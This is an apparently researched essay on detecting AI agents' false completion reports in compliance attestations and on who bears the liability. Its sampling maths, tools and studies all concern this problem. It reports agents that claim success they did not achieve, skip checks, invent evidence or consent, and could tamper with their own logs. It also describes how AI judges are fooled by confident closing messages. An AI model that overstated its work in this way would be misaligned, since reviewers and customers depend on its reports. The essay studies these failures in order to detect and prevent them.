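A log lists events in the order they happened, but a reviewer usually wants to start from a sentence in the report. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system for tracing a claim back to the records behind it. The system copies the session's messages, tool calls and results unchanged. An AI model then groups these records into pieces of work and adds labelled links between them. The labels show, for example, that an action produced a file, that a test checked a result, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. The reviewer selects a claim, follows its links and opens the original records.

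In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and the first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. Its final report mentioned one passing run, but a reviewer could see from the log which test covered which behaviour.

The officer could do the same by hand, after splitting the report into single claims. ("I reviewed and tested the firewall" contains two.)

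| Sentence in the report | What the log should contain | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the password policy" | A call that returned the policy's full text | Whether the policy is good enough |
| "I tested the account lockout" | The test and its result | Whether the test covered every system |
| "No requirement failed" | A result for all 110, with no failures | Whether each test could have detected a failure |
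| "All 110 are met" | Relevant evidence for all 110 | Whether the evidence justifies each "Met" |

The third claim takes more work to check than the first two because it is about something that did not happen. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that looks only at the log entries cited for a claim to confirm that an agent took an action, but searches every recorded call to confirm that the agent never used a tool.

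LEDGER's links are less reliable than its records because the software copies the records mechanically, while the links are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". They demonstrate the system on two sessions and do not measure how often the links are right. A reviewer should use a link to find a record, then read the record itself. If the requirements are in a numbered list and the agent worked through them one at a time, a program that looks for missing entries may be enough.

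### Who has to hold the log

An agent that can write to its own log can add false entries, just as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 invented a user's consent. Even a log that nobody can alter afterwards is of little use if the agent decides what goes into it. The maker of *Arcaeon Ledger*, a logging tool, concedes that such a log "is still self-report" and recommends recording calls in a separate process that the agent cannot skip or see.

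*Assay* (2026) describes a system that keeps evidence about AI-written code and signs each entry. In a supervised set-up, the process that runs the agent's tool calls holds the secret key, and the agent never sees it. The recorder must also catch every tool call, because otherwise a missing entry might mean only that the software failed to record a check the agent made. Kim and colleagues note that their recording method may miss some tool calls, so they also keep the full transcript.

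These precautions protect the officer from the agent, but the contractor could still deceive the customer. Assay uses the same key to sign entries and to check them, so a contractor that holds the key could add 38 entries after the fact. The customer needs somebody other than the contractor to hold the log, or at least a copy of it. Dembowski (2026), in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, wrote in April that outsiders had no standard way to check whether anybody had tampered with an agent's log. Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, lists several proposed formats, including one with an independent custodian. Both documents are individual proposals for internet standards, which nobody is obliged to follow.

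In the meantime, on the day it files the score, the contractor could give the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the log's contents. Any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint, but the fingerprint would not reveal changes made before that day.

### How many requirements to examine

Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and an officer with limited time will probably do that for a sample. Suppose the agent skipped k of n checks and the officer examines m of the n at random. The chance of finding at least one skipped check is

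1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every item in the sample comes from the checks the agent did make. With 38 of 110 checks skipped and a sample of five, it is

(72 × 71 × 70 × 69 × 68) / (110 × 109 × 108 × 107 × 106) ≈ 0.11,

so the officer has an 89% chance of finding a gap.

| Checks skipped | Sample of 5 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 55 |
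|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 89% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 11 | 42% | 67% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 18% | 50% |

A small sample is therefore very likely to expose an agent that skipped a third of its work. An officer who asks for the evidence behind five requirements will probably catch the false report in the example, so it is hard to argue that a reasonable inquiry would have been too expensive.

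A sample cannot show that an agent checked all 110 requirements. One skipped check makes "I verified all 110" false, and a sample of 20 would miss it 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the officer would have to examine 105 of the 110. If a sample of 20 turns up no skipped checks, the officer can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent skipped at most 13. If 13 were skipped and those requirements turned out to be unmet, the true score would be at most 97.

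The officer can use software to confirm that all 110 requirements have log entries, and have people sample the quality of the evidence. If a full comparison is impossible, the officer should sign a narrower statement, such as "we examined the evidence for 20 requirements chosen at random and found no gaps". That would be true, but it may not meet the terms of a form that asks about every requirement.

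The formula also assumes that the sample is random. If the agent worked down the list and stopped after 72, an officer who looks at the first five requirements will find nothing wrong. The agent should not choose the sample or know it in advance. Finally, the formula assumes that the officer recognises a skipped check. If the agent invented evidence good enough to fool the officer half the time, the chance of catching it with a sample of five would fall from 89% to 62%.

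### Asking another model to judge

Some business leaders use one AI system to check another's output. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, calls this practice "an accident waiting to happen". Advani's study supports that warning, at least for AI judges that must infer from a transcript whether an agent finished its task.

Advani looked for what the paper calls false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the system it was working on shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database contains no refund. The main data came from a public benchmark with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents'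 closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". Human reviewers read 200 of the messages and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

The agents claimed success in 616 (36%) of the failures. The rate was 45–48% for the airline and the shop but 3% for the phone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that outside checking discourages false claims, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one setting where the customer could check. In a second benchmark, older models reported success in 75.8% of the failures where they gave an explicit status.

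These percentages are shares of failures, and a customer cannot tell which runs have failed. If the agents also claimed success in all 8,146 runs that did succeed, about 7% of their claims were false. That rate is far lower than on OverclaimBench, but these tasks were short and had definite results.

Advani then used five models to judge a sample of the runs. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Neither checklists nor the full task specification helped. The judges rated false successes as more complete than failures that the agent had admitted.

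According to Advani, the judges took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had done the work. Sonnet did best when Advani deleted the closing message. But removing the prose does not solve the whole problem, because on the second benchmark the judges saw only lists of tool calls, and the best score was 0.54. There they seemed to treat a long list of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had only looked things up.

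A simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani moved it between the airline and the shop without retraining. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should read, and checking directly what the agent changed when the stakes are high.

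The judges are all older models, and current ones may do better. Performance also depends on how much a judge has to work out. The OverclaimBench judge had less to work out because it received a list of the untouched files. An officer who wants a second model to check the report should likewise have ordinary software compare the report with the log first, then give the model the result.

### Reading the model's internal activity

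In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) look for signs of false reports in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. They train a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, on those numbers at the first step, in the last few steps and at the final report. The probe estimates the risk that the report will overstate what the agent did. If the risk passes a threshold, the software prompts the agent to review its record and correct itself before it continues or answers.

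The researchers tested this on 3,210 runs, 940 of them with false reports. Most of the impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues' study of agents that hide failures. The probe reached 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model, on the same kind of score that Advani used. The best AI judge for each model reached 0.83 to 0.84, so judges can perform better than they did for Advani.

The correction step cut false reports substantially, though telling the agent to be honest also achieved a lot by itself.

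| Model | Original prompt | Honesty prompt | Honesty prompt and MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 57.9% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The percentages are the share of runs on the test tasks that ended in a false report. A compliance team can add a sentence about honesty to the agent's instructions, but it usually cannot run a probe, because MCAIR needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT do not have. The tests covered only three small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

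The probe's scores may also overstate its accuracy. Of the 2,270 honest runs in the data, 1,431 came from tasks the agent could complete, while every false report came from a task it could not complete. A probe could therefore score fairly well by recognising that a task had gone wrong, without detecting whether the agent was about to hide the failure. Developers are best placed to test the method on large models, and they could give customers the risk score alongside the report. The officer would still need the log to find out which checks the agent had skipped.

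### How well people check AI output

Many companies do not check consistently. Ethisphere, a business-ethics firm, found that 85% of companies have a written AI policy, but only 32% monitor or audit how staff use AI tools and 15% require documentation of AI-assisted work. A company that doesn't require documentation may have trouble proving that anyone reviewed a report, even if somebody did.

Compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that check it (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). The figure appears to come from a survey by Enhesa, which sells regulatory information. Respondents were sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinational companies, and 40% of teams acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance "always or often" without expert review (Wright,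 2026, *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*).

The survey does not show that skipping checks caused the fines. An overworked team may skip checks and miss deadlines for the same reason, and a company with factories in 30 countries has more rules to break and more AI output to review. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Links Unverified AI Guidance to Higher Regulatory Fines* (2026) mentions that teams that put sensitive data into personal AI tools also reported far more problems, which suggests that some teams are careless generally. Enhesa also has an interest in the result, since it uses Quentic's *Enhancing compliance with AI* to promote its content as more reliable than a generic AI model. Unchecked output quite plausibly leads to some fines, but there is little reason to expect checking to cut them by two-thirds.

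People who do check can still be misled by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

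These rates come from reading mammograms, so they do not carry over directly to checking security evidence. But the radiologists could see the image, while an officer who reads only the agent's report has nothing to check it against. Expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it, so hiring a qualified reviewer may not be enough.

A company can reduce the risk by hiding the agent's verdicts until the reviewer has looked at the evidence for each sampled requirement and decided "Met" or "Not Met". It can also test its reviewers by removing the evidence for a few requirements from a practice file and counting how many gaps they find. If they approve the practice file anyway, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that its requirements were met.

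## Deployer, developer and user compared

Checking an agent's report against its log takes little effort, but the law does not always make the party that failed to check bear the loss. The table applies each body of law to the contractor with 110 requirements. It assumes that some of the 38 unchecked controls were missing and that everyone at the contractor honestly believed the report. Some of these rules do not govern defence contracts, so their rows show what a similar rule would do.

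| Rule | Who can be liable | On what fault | To whom | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | The contractor | Carelessness | The customer, for a proven loss | The developer |
| False Claims Act | The contractor, perhaps the officer | Knowledge or reckless disregard | The government | Both, because they believed the report |
| Breach of contract | The contractor | None | The customer, for a proven loss | The officer and the developer |
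| A review duty like the FDA's | The contractor | None, if nobody reviewed the report | The regulator | The developer |
| A reasonable-inquiry rule like Rule 11 | The officer, usually the firm too | Carelessness | The body that received the score | The developer |
| A certificate like section 302's | The officer | Certifying an evaluation that was incomplete | The regulator | The compliance lead and the developer |
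| A certificate like section 906's | The officer | Knowledge | The state, as prosecutor | The officer, who believed the report |
| Section 552, if an outside auditor approved the file | The auditor | Carelessness | Customers it knew would receive its report | The developer |
| An EU-style declaration | The contractor | None | The regulator | The developer and any adviser |
| EU product liability | The developer | None, but the agent must be defective | Injured individuals | The developer, because the loss is financial |
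| Causing a false claim, as alleged against eClinicalWorks | A vendor that deceived its customers or a certifier | Knowledge or reckless disregard | The government | The developer of a general-purpose model |

Nine of the eleven rules apply to whoever made or signed a statement. This suits regulators because every filing gives them a name and address. The developer signs nothing, and neither of the two rules aimed at it works here, because one does not cover financial loss and the other requires proof that the developer itself deceived somebody.

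Courts may yet find other routes to vendor liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. But Workday's software allegedly did a task that employers delegate, helping to decide who got a job. A vendor whose AI agent only reports to the vendor's own customer is further from the person harmed.

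The relying party recovers least when the signer is honest. A customer can then recover only a loss it can prove, and a bank that lent money because the contractor had won the contract probably recovers nothing from anyone.

### The Hand formula

A common way to decide who should have taken more care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge case decided by Judge Learned Hand. The Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Two nearby tugs could have kept her afloat if anyone on board had noticed the leak. Hand held that her owner should have had someone there during working hours, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The attendant had also made up a story about his absence, which Hand treated as evidence that he had no excuse.

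Hand reasoned that care is due when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it removes.

Suppose a false compliance report costs the customer $120,000 when it does harm, and that P, the share of reports that do harm, is 5%. The expected loss is then $6,000 per report. (These figures and those in the next table are invented.) OverclaimBench gives a rough idea of how often a report hides a gap, but P must be much lower than those rates because many skipped checks concern controls that work.

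| Precaution | Who pays | Cost | Share of loss removed | Saving per report | Reports needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine five requirements at random | User | $500 per report | 60% | $3,600 | 1 |
| Match reports to logs automatically | Deployer | $30,000 a year | 90% | $5,400 | 6 a year |
| Retrain the model to disclose gaps | Developer | $20 million, once | 50% | $3,000 | 6,667 over the model's life |

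For a single report, the user can prevent harm most cheaply. The spot check would be worth making even if only 0.7% of reports did harm. The logging system makes sense for a company that produces many reports. But a company whose staff already make spot checks would need to produce 14 reports a year to justify it, because less risk remains to remove. In the example, the contractor pays for both precautions because it employs the user.

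### One developer, thousands of deployers

Suppose the developer has 2,000 customers who each produce five such reports while the model is in use. Across those 10,000 reports, retraining would save $30 million, which is more than it costs. If every user already makes the spot check, retraining would save only another $12 million, which is less than it costs. With 50,000 reports, retraining would save another $60 million even with the spot checks, so users should make the checks and the developer should retrain the model.

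Suppose the developer could also build log matching into the product for $2 million. Over 10,000 reports, this would save $54 million, whereas spot checks would cost users $5 million and save $36 million. The developer would then be the cheapest preventer. Log matching would leave an expected loss of $600 per report. A spot check would cost $500 and remove only $360 of that loss, so on these numbers the user would no longer need to check. In practice, some sampling would still be worthwhile because a person can notice weak evidence that a matching program would accept.

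The developer has little reason to spend the $2 million if other people bear the whole loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them encourages it to invest too little. It concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the companies that build and run agents.

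A judge would struggle to find the actual costs, since only the developer knows what retraining costs. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes that a court instead decide which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, and make that party pay. For an agent sold to check compliance, that party is often the vendor. For a general-purpose model, it is more likely the deployer, which knows what it will use the report for.

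### Leaving liability with the signer

The argument for leaving liability with the signer is that the signer is the last person who can stop a false statement before anyone relies on it, by refusing to sign. The customer also knows whom to pursue, and nobody has to argue in court about how a developer trained its model. Judges have mostly taken this approach with lawyers who file invented citations.

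Officers who sign attestations can catch overclaims but cannot make agents produce fewer of them. Ten thousand officers could spend $5 million on spot checks without improving any model, and they would have to repeat the checks for the next set of reports. Customers who never check the reports cannot tell which agents are more honest, which limits the pressure that dissatisfied customers might create by switching, though published benchmarks help. An individual officer is also unlikely to have $120,000 to compensate a customer.

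### Strict liability for deployers

A deployer could instead be strictly liable to anyone harmed by its agent's false report. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) favours strict liability because it would stop firms using an agent's apparent reasoning as a defence. The deployer chose the agent, holds the log and keeps the money it saves on wages. Strict liability would also remove the False Claims Act's incentive to avoid software that would reveal false reports, because the deployer would have to pay whether or not it knew a report was false.

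One objection to strict liability is that a company that checked every log entry but was fooled by forged evidence would owe as much as one that checked nothing. However, the careful company would pay less often, and legislators could limit strict liability to compensation and reserve penalties for people at fault. Small suppliers are a harder problem because they may be unable to pay or to buy insurance.

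Negligence law might produce a similar result without new legislation. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers know or ought to know that such harm can happen. If courts reason the same way about overclaims, a deployer that checks nothing will rarely win, but one that can show approval gates, logs and test records would have a defence. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to preserve that kind of evidence.

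### A developer share for known, measured defects

A compromise would make the developer pay part of the loss if it had measured the defect that caused the harm but had neither fixed it nor warned users effectively. There is a precedent in Colorado, where a 2026 law assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault in some discrimination cases over automated decisions, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

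Bearing even a modest share of the loss could change what developers do. If the developer bore 25% of the expected loss on 10,000 unchecked reports, it would owe $15 million. Building in log matching would cost $2 million and save it $13.5 million. Retraining would cost $20 million and save it only $7.5 million, so the developer would rightly choose log matching.

Developers might reply that they cannot promise to eliminate false completion claims, and recent evidence on this is mixed. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that OpenAI's system card shows the model fabricating completed work at a much lower rate than its predecessor. But Smyth and colleagues cite research in which standard safety training removed misbehaviour from chat-style tests but not from agent tasks. The difficulty of eliminating false claims is a good reason not to require perfect models,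 but a weaker reason to sell a compliance agent without a log check, because the check does not depend on the model being honest.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers, as corporations, can negotiate how to share the risk. A large bank probably can, but a small contractor usually has to accept standard terms.

Other theories of developer liability would have to be extended to cover the contractor's case. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. That would help the contractor only if a court treated a grader that rewards false reports as a similar flaw. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions proposals to make developers give up profits they earned unjustly at others' expense, but the developer charged the contractor only $6,000, so it has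 little profit to give up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability for developers, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

### Allocation by type of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would make liability depend on how the person and the agent were working together when things went wrong. Each kind of relationship has a human counterpart with its own legal rules.

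| Relationship | Human or legal counterpart | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | Using a tool | Ordinary product rules decide |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if the agent took a risky step without asking |
| The agent advises and the person acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, unless the advice hid what was needed to check it |
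| The agent pursues a goal of its own | An employee off on a "frolic" | The developer, strictly |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal but not that way of reaching it, so Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without confirmation.

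To classify a step, a court would read the log for a goal set by a person, a chain of actions connecting that goal to the harmful step, and the agent's permissions. It would also consider whether the step was risky enough to need confirmation.

An overclaim involves two stages. When the agent stopped after 72 checks, it was choosing how to carry out the compliance lead's instruction, which counts in the lead's favour. The officer who then signed was acting on the agent's advice and had a duty to "cross-examine" it. If the product displayed "110 verified" with no way to see the evidence, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it displayed "72 of 110 have log entries" and the officer signed anyway, the contractor should bear the loss. Liability would then depend largely on what the screen showed, which a developer can easily change.

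Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents would have to get confirmation before high-risk acts, show their sources and uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If logs are missing or inadequate, a court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging.

The comparison with independent contractors is the weakest part of Yao's framework. A customer harmed by a human contractor can usually sue that contractor, so someone can still be made to pay even if the employer isn't liable. An agent cannot pay, so the customer's claim would depend on a court accepting the developer in its place. The defence contractor's promise to the Pentagon also does not depend on who did the checks. A human assessor's failure to do the 38 checks would not excuse the company, and an agent's failure shouldn't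 either. The framework is therefore more useful for dividing a loss between developer and deployer than for deciding whether to compensate the customer.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes, that users may click through confirmations out of habit, and that the companies most likely to be liable control the logs.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system at their own expense. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, press reports focused on operators who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had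 to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users while providers disclaim responsibility for the harm. It gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. An officer who signs for an agent's work could end up in the same position.

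Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that operators don't always get the blame. For example, after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, attention turned to its software. The machine's operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

Whether the officer is a crumple zone depends on what the officer could see and do. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) requires accountable people to have both discretion and reason to fear punishment, and describes people in crumple zones as having only the fear. An officer who can open the log, delay the filing and refuse to sign has discretion, and can fairly be penalised for not checking it. An employee who must approve a report every minute, as robo-signers did, has almost none, and the same is true of a signer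 whose product doesn't show a log.

Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people put more responsibility on a human who worked with an AI than on one who did the same job with another human. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. At first they could blame the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user or the AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

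The range is wide, and none of the scenarios involved a false attestation. But such a shift could be expensive for a customer who failed to question a report, because some American states still bar victims from recovering anything if they were even slightly at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Suppose a victim who loses $100,000 is 1% at fault, one defendant is 98% at fault, and another is 1% at fault. The victim could collect $99,000 from either defendant. Joint and several liability would protect customers when the main wrongdoer is bankrupt, but it could leave a slightly careless user with almost the whole bill. A rule that applied to companies but not to their employees would avoid that.

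### What contracts and insurers do now

Companies can agree in advance who will pay for a false report. A contractor with bargaining power might demand an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses, from the vendor of its compliance agent. That promise is useful only if the vendor can afford to pay, though, and developers' standard terms have more often capped liability at about a year's fees. American courts have also generally refused to let a company found liable under the False Claims Act pass that liability to someone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts between a deployer and its supplier do not protect outsiders.

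Insurance could fill some of these gaps, but insurers have begun to withdraw cover. Until recently, many policies covered AI risks because they did not mention them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system able to create text or code, which would apply to the contractor's agent.

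The new forms exclude bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A false compliance report usually causes none of these, so the forms matter less to the contractor than changes to directors and officers (D&O) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies. D&O cover protects executives against claims over how they run a company, and E&O cover protects against mistakes in professional services.

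In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for both directors and officers (D&O) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). It applies to any use of AI and to a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else produced with AI. An officer who signed an AI agent's report could therefore lose D&O cover. An outside auditor who never used AI, but missed test results that the client's agent had invented, could lose E&O cover. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns in *The AI Coverage Gap* that even incidental use of AI tools may trigger some exclusions.

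A company with several policies may still find that none of them pays. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls this "gap risk" and explains that cover often depends on how the claimant describes the claim, not on the technology. Cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but insurers did not design it for liability over what an AI writes. If thieves exploited one of the 38 missing controls, the contractor's cyber policy might pay for the breach but not for the false score.

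Nobody knows how common the exclusions will become. Insurance Journal reported that, as of July 2026, insurers were still deciding, and some might prefer to charge more for AI risks. A few already sell policies that expressly cover them. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with good logs and confirmation steps, which would reward care before anything goes wrong. *Delegation Rights* (2026) raises the possibility of requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond. Without such a requirement, strict liability could bankrupt a small contractor and still leave its customer uncompensated.

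### Designing a better attestation rule

Many attestation rules date from when a person did the checking. Legislators and agencies could adapt them without first deciding every question about developers.

The simplest change would make the signer state what was checked and by whom. The officer might write, "Software found log entries for all 110 requirements, and our security manager examined the evidence for 20," rather than affirming only that the company complies. An officer whose agent had made only 72 of the 110 checks would then have to discover the gap, disclose it or make up a number. Making up a number is a knowing lie, so the defence of honest belief would become much narrower, though there is a danger that someone would let the agent fill in the form.

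Such a statement needs supporting records. CMMC already requires contractors to keep assessment evidence, and could also require them to keep the agent's logs. Something other than the agent should do the recording, as *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* also recommends. Where a vendor controls the logging, the vendor should bear the duty. *Delegation Rights* would make an agent's provider responsible for missing logs and misleading compliance claims. According to The Regulatory Review, Mark Warner's Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions. The bill may not cover a compliance agent sold to businesses.

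Signers also need to know how much checking is enough. A rule could protect an officer from penalties if software had matched every claim to a log entry and a competent person had examined 20 randomly chosen requirements without finding a gap. This would keep powerless or unlucky signers from being blamed and give careful companies something definite to show an insurer. But companies might do no more than the defined check, and developers might train agents to pass it. The agency would have to revise the check as agents change.

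An honest officer should still be protected from punishment, but the contractor should repay the customer's proven loss if the score turns out to be false, even if everyone followed the procedure. The contractor could then seek a share of that money from a developer that knew about the defect.

Finally, anyone who learns that an attestation is false should have to correct it promptly, which MORSECORP failed to do, and tell the people who relied on it. A 30-day deadline would match the False Claims Act's window for reduced damages. Combined with a required check, this duty would make it harder for companies to stay ignorant on purpose. It should apply to developers too. A developer that discovers its model skips parts of long reviews could warn every deployer at once, and each deployer could then recheck the reports its officers had signed.
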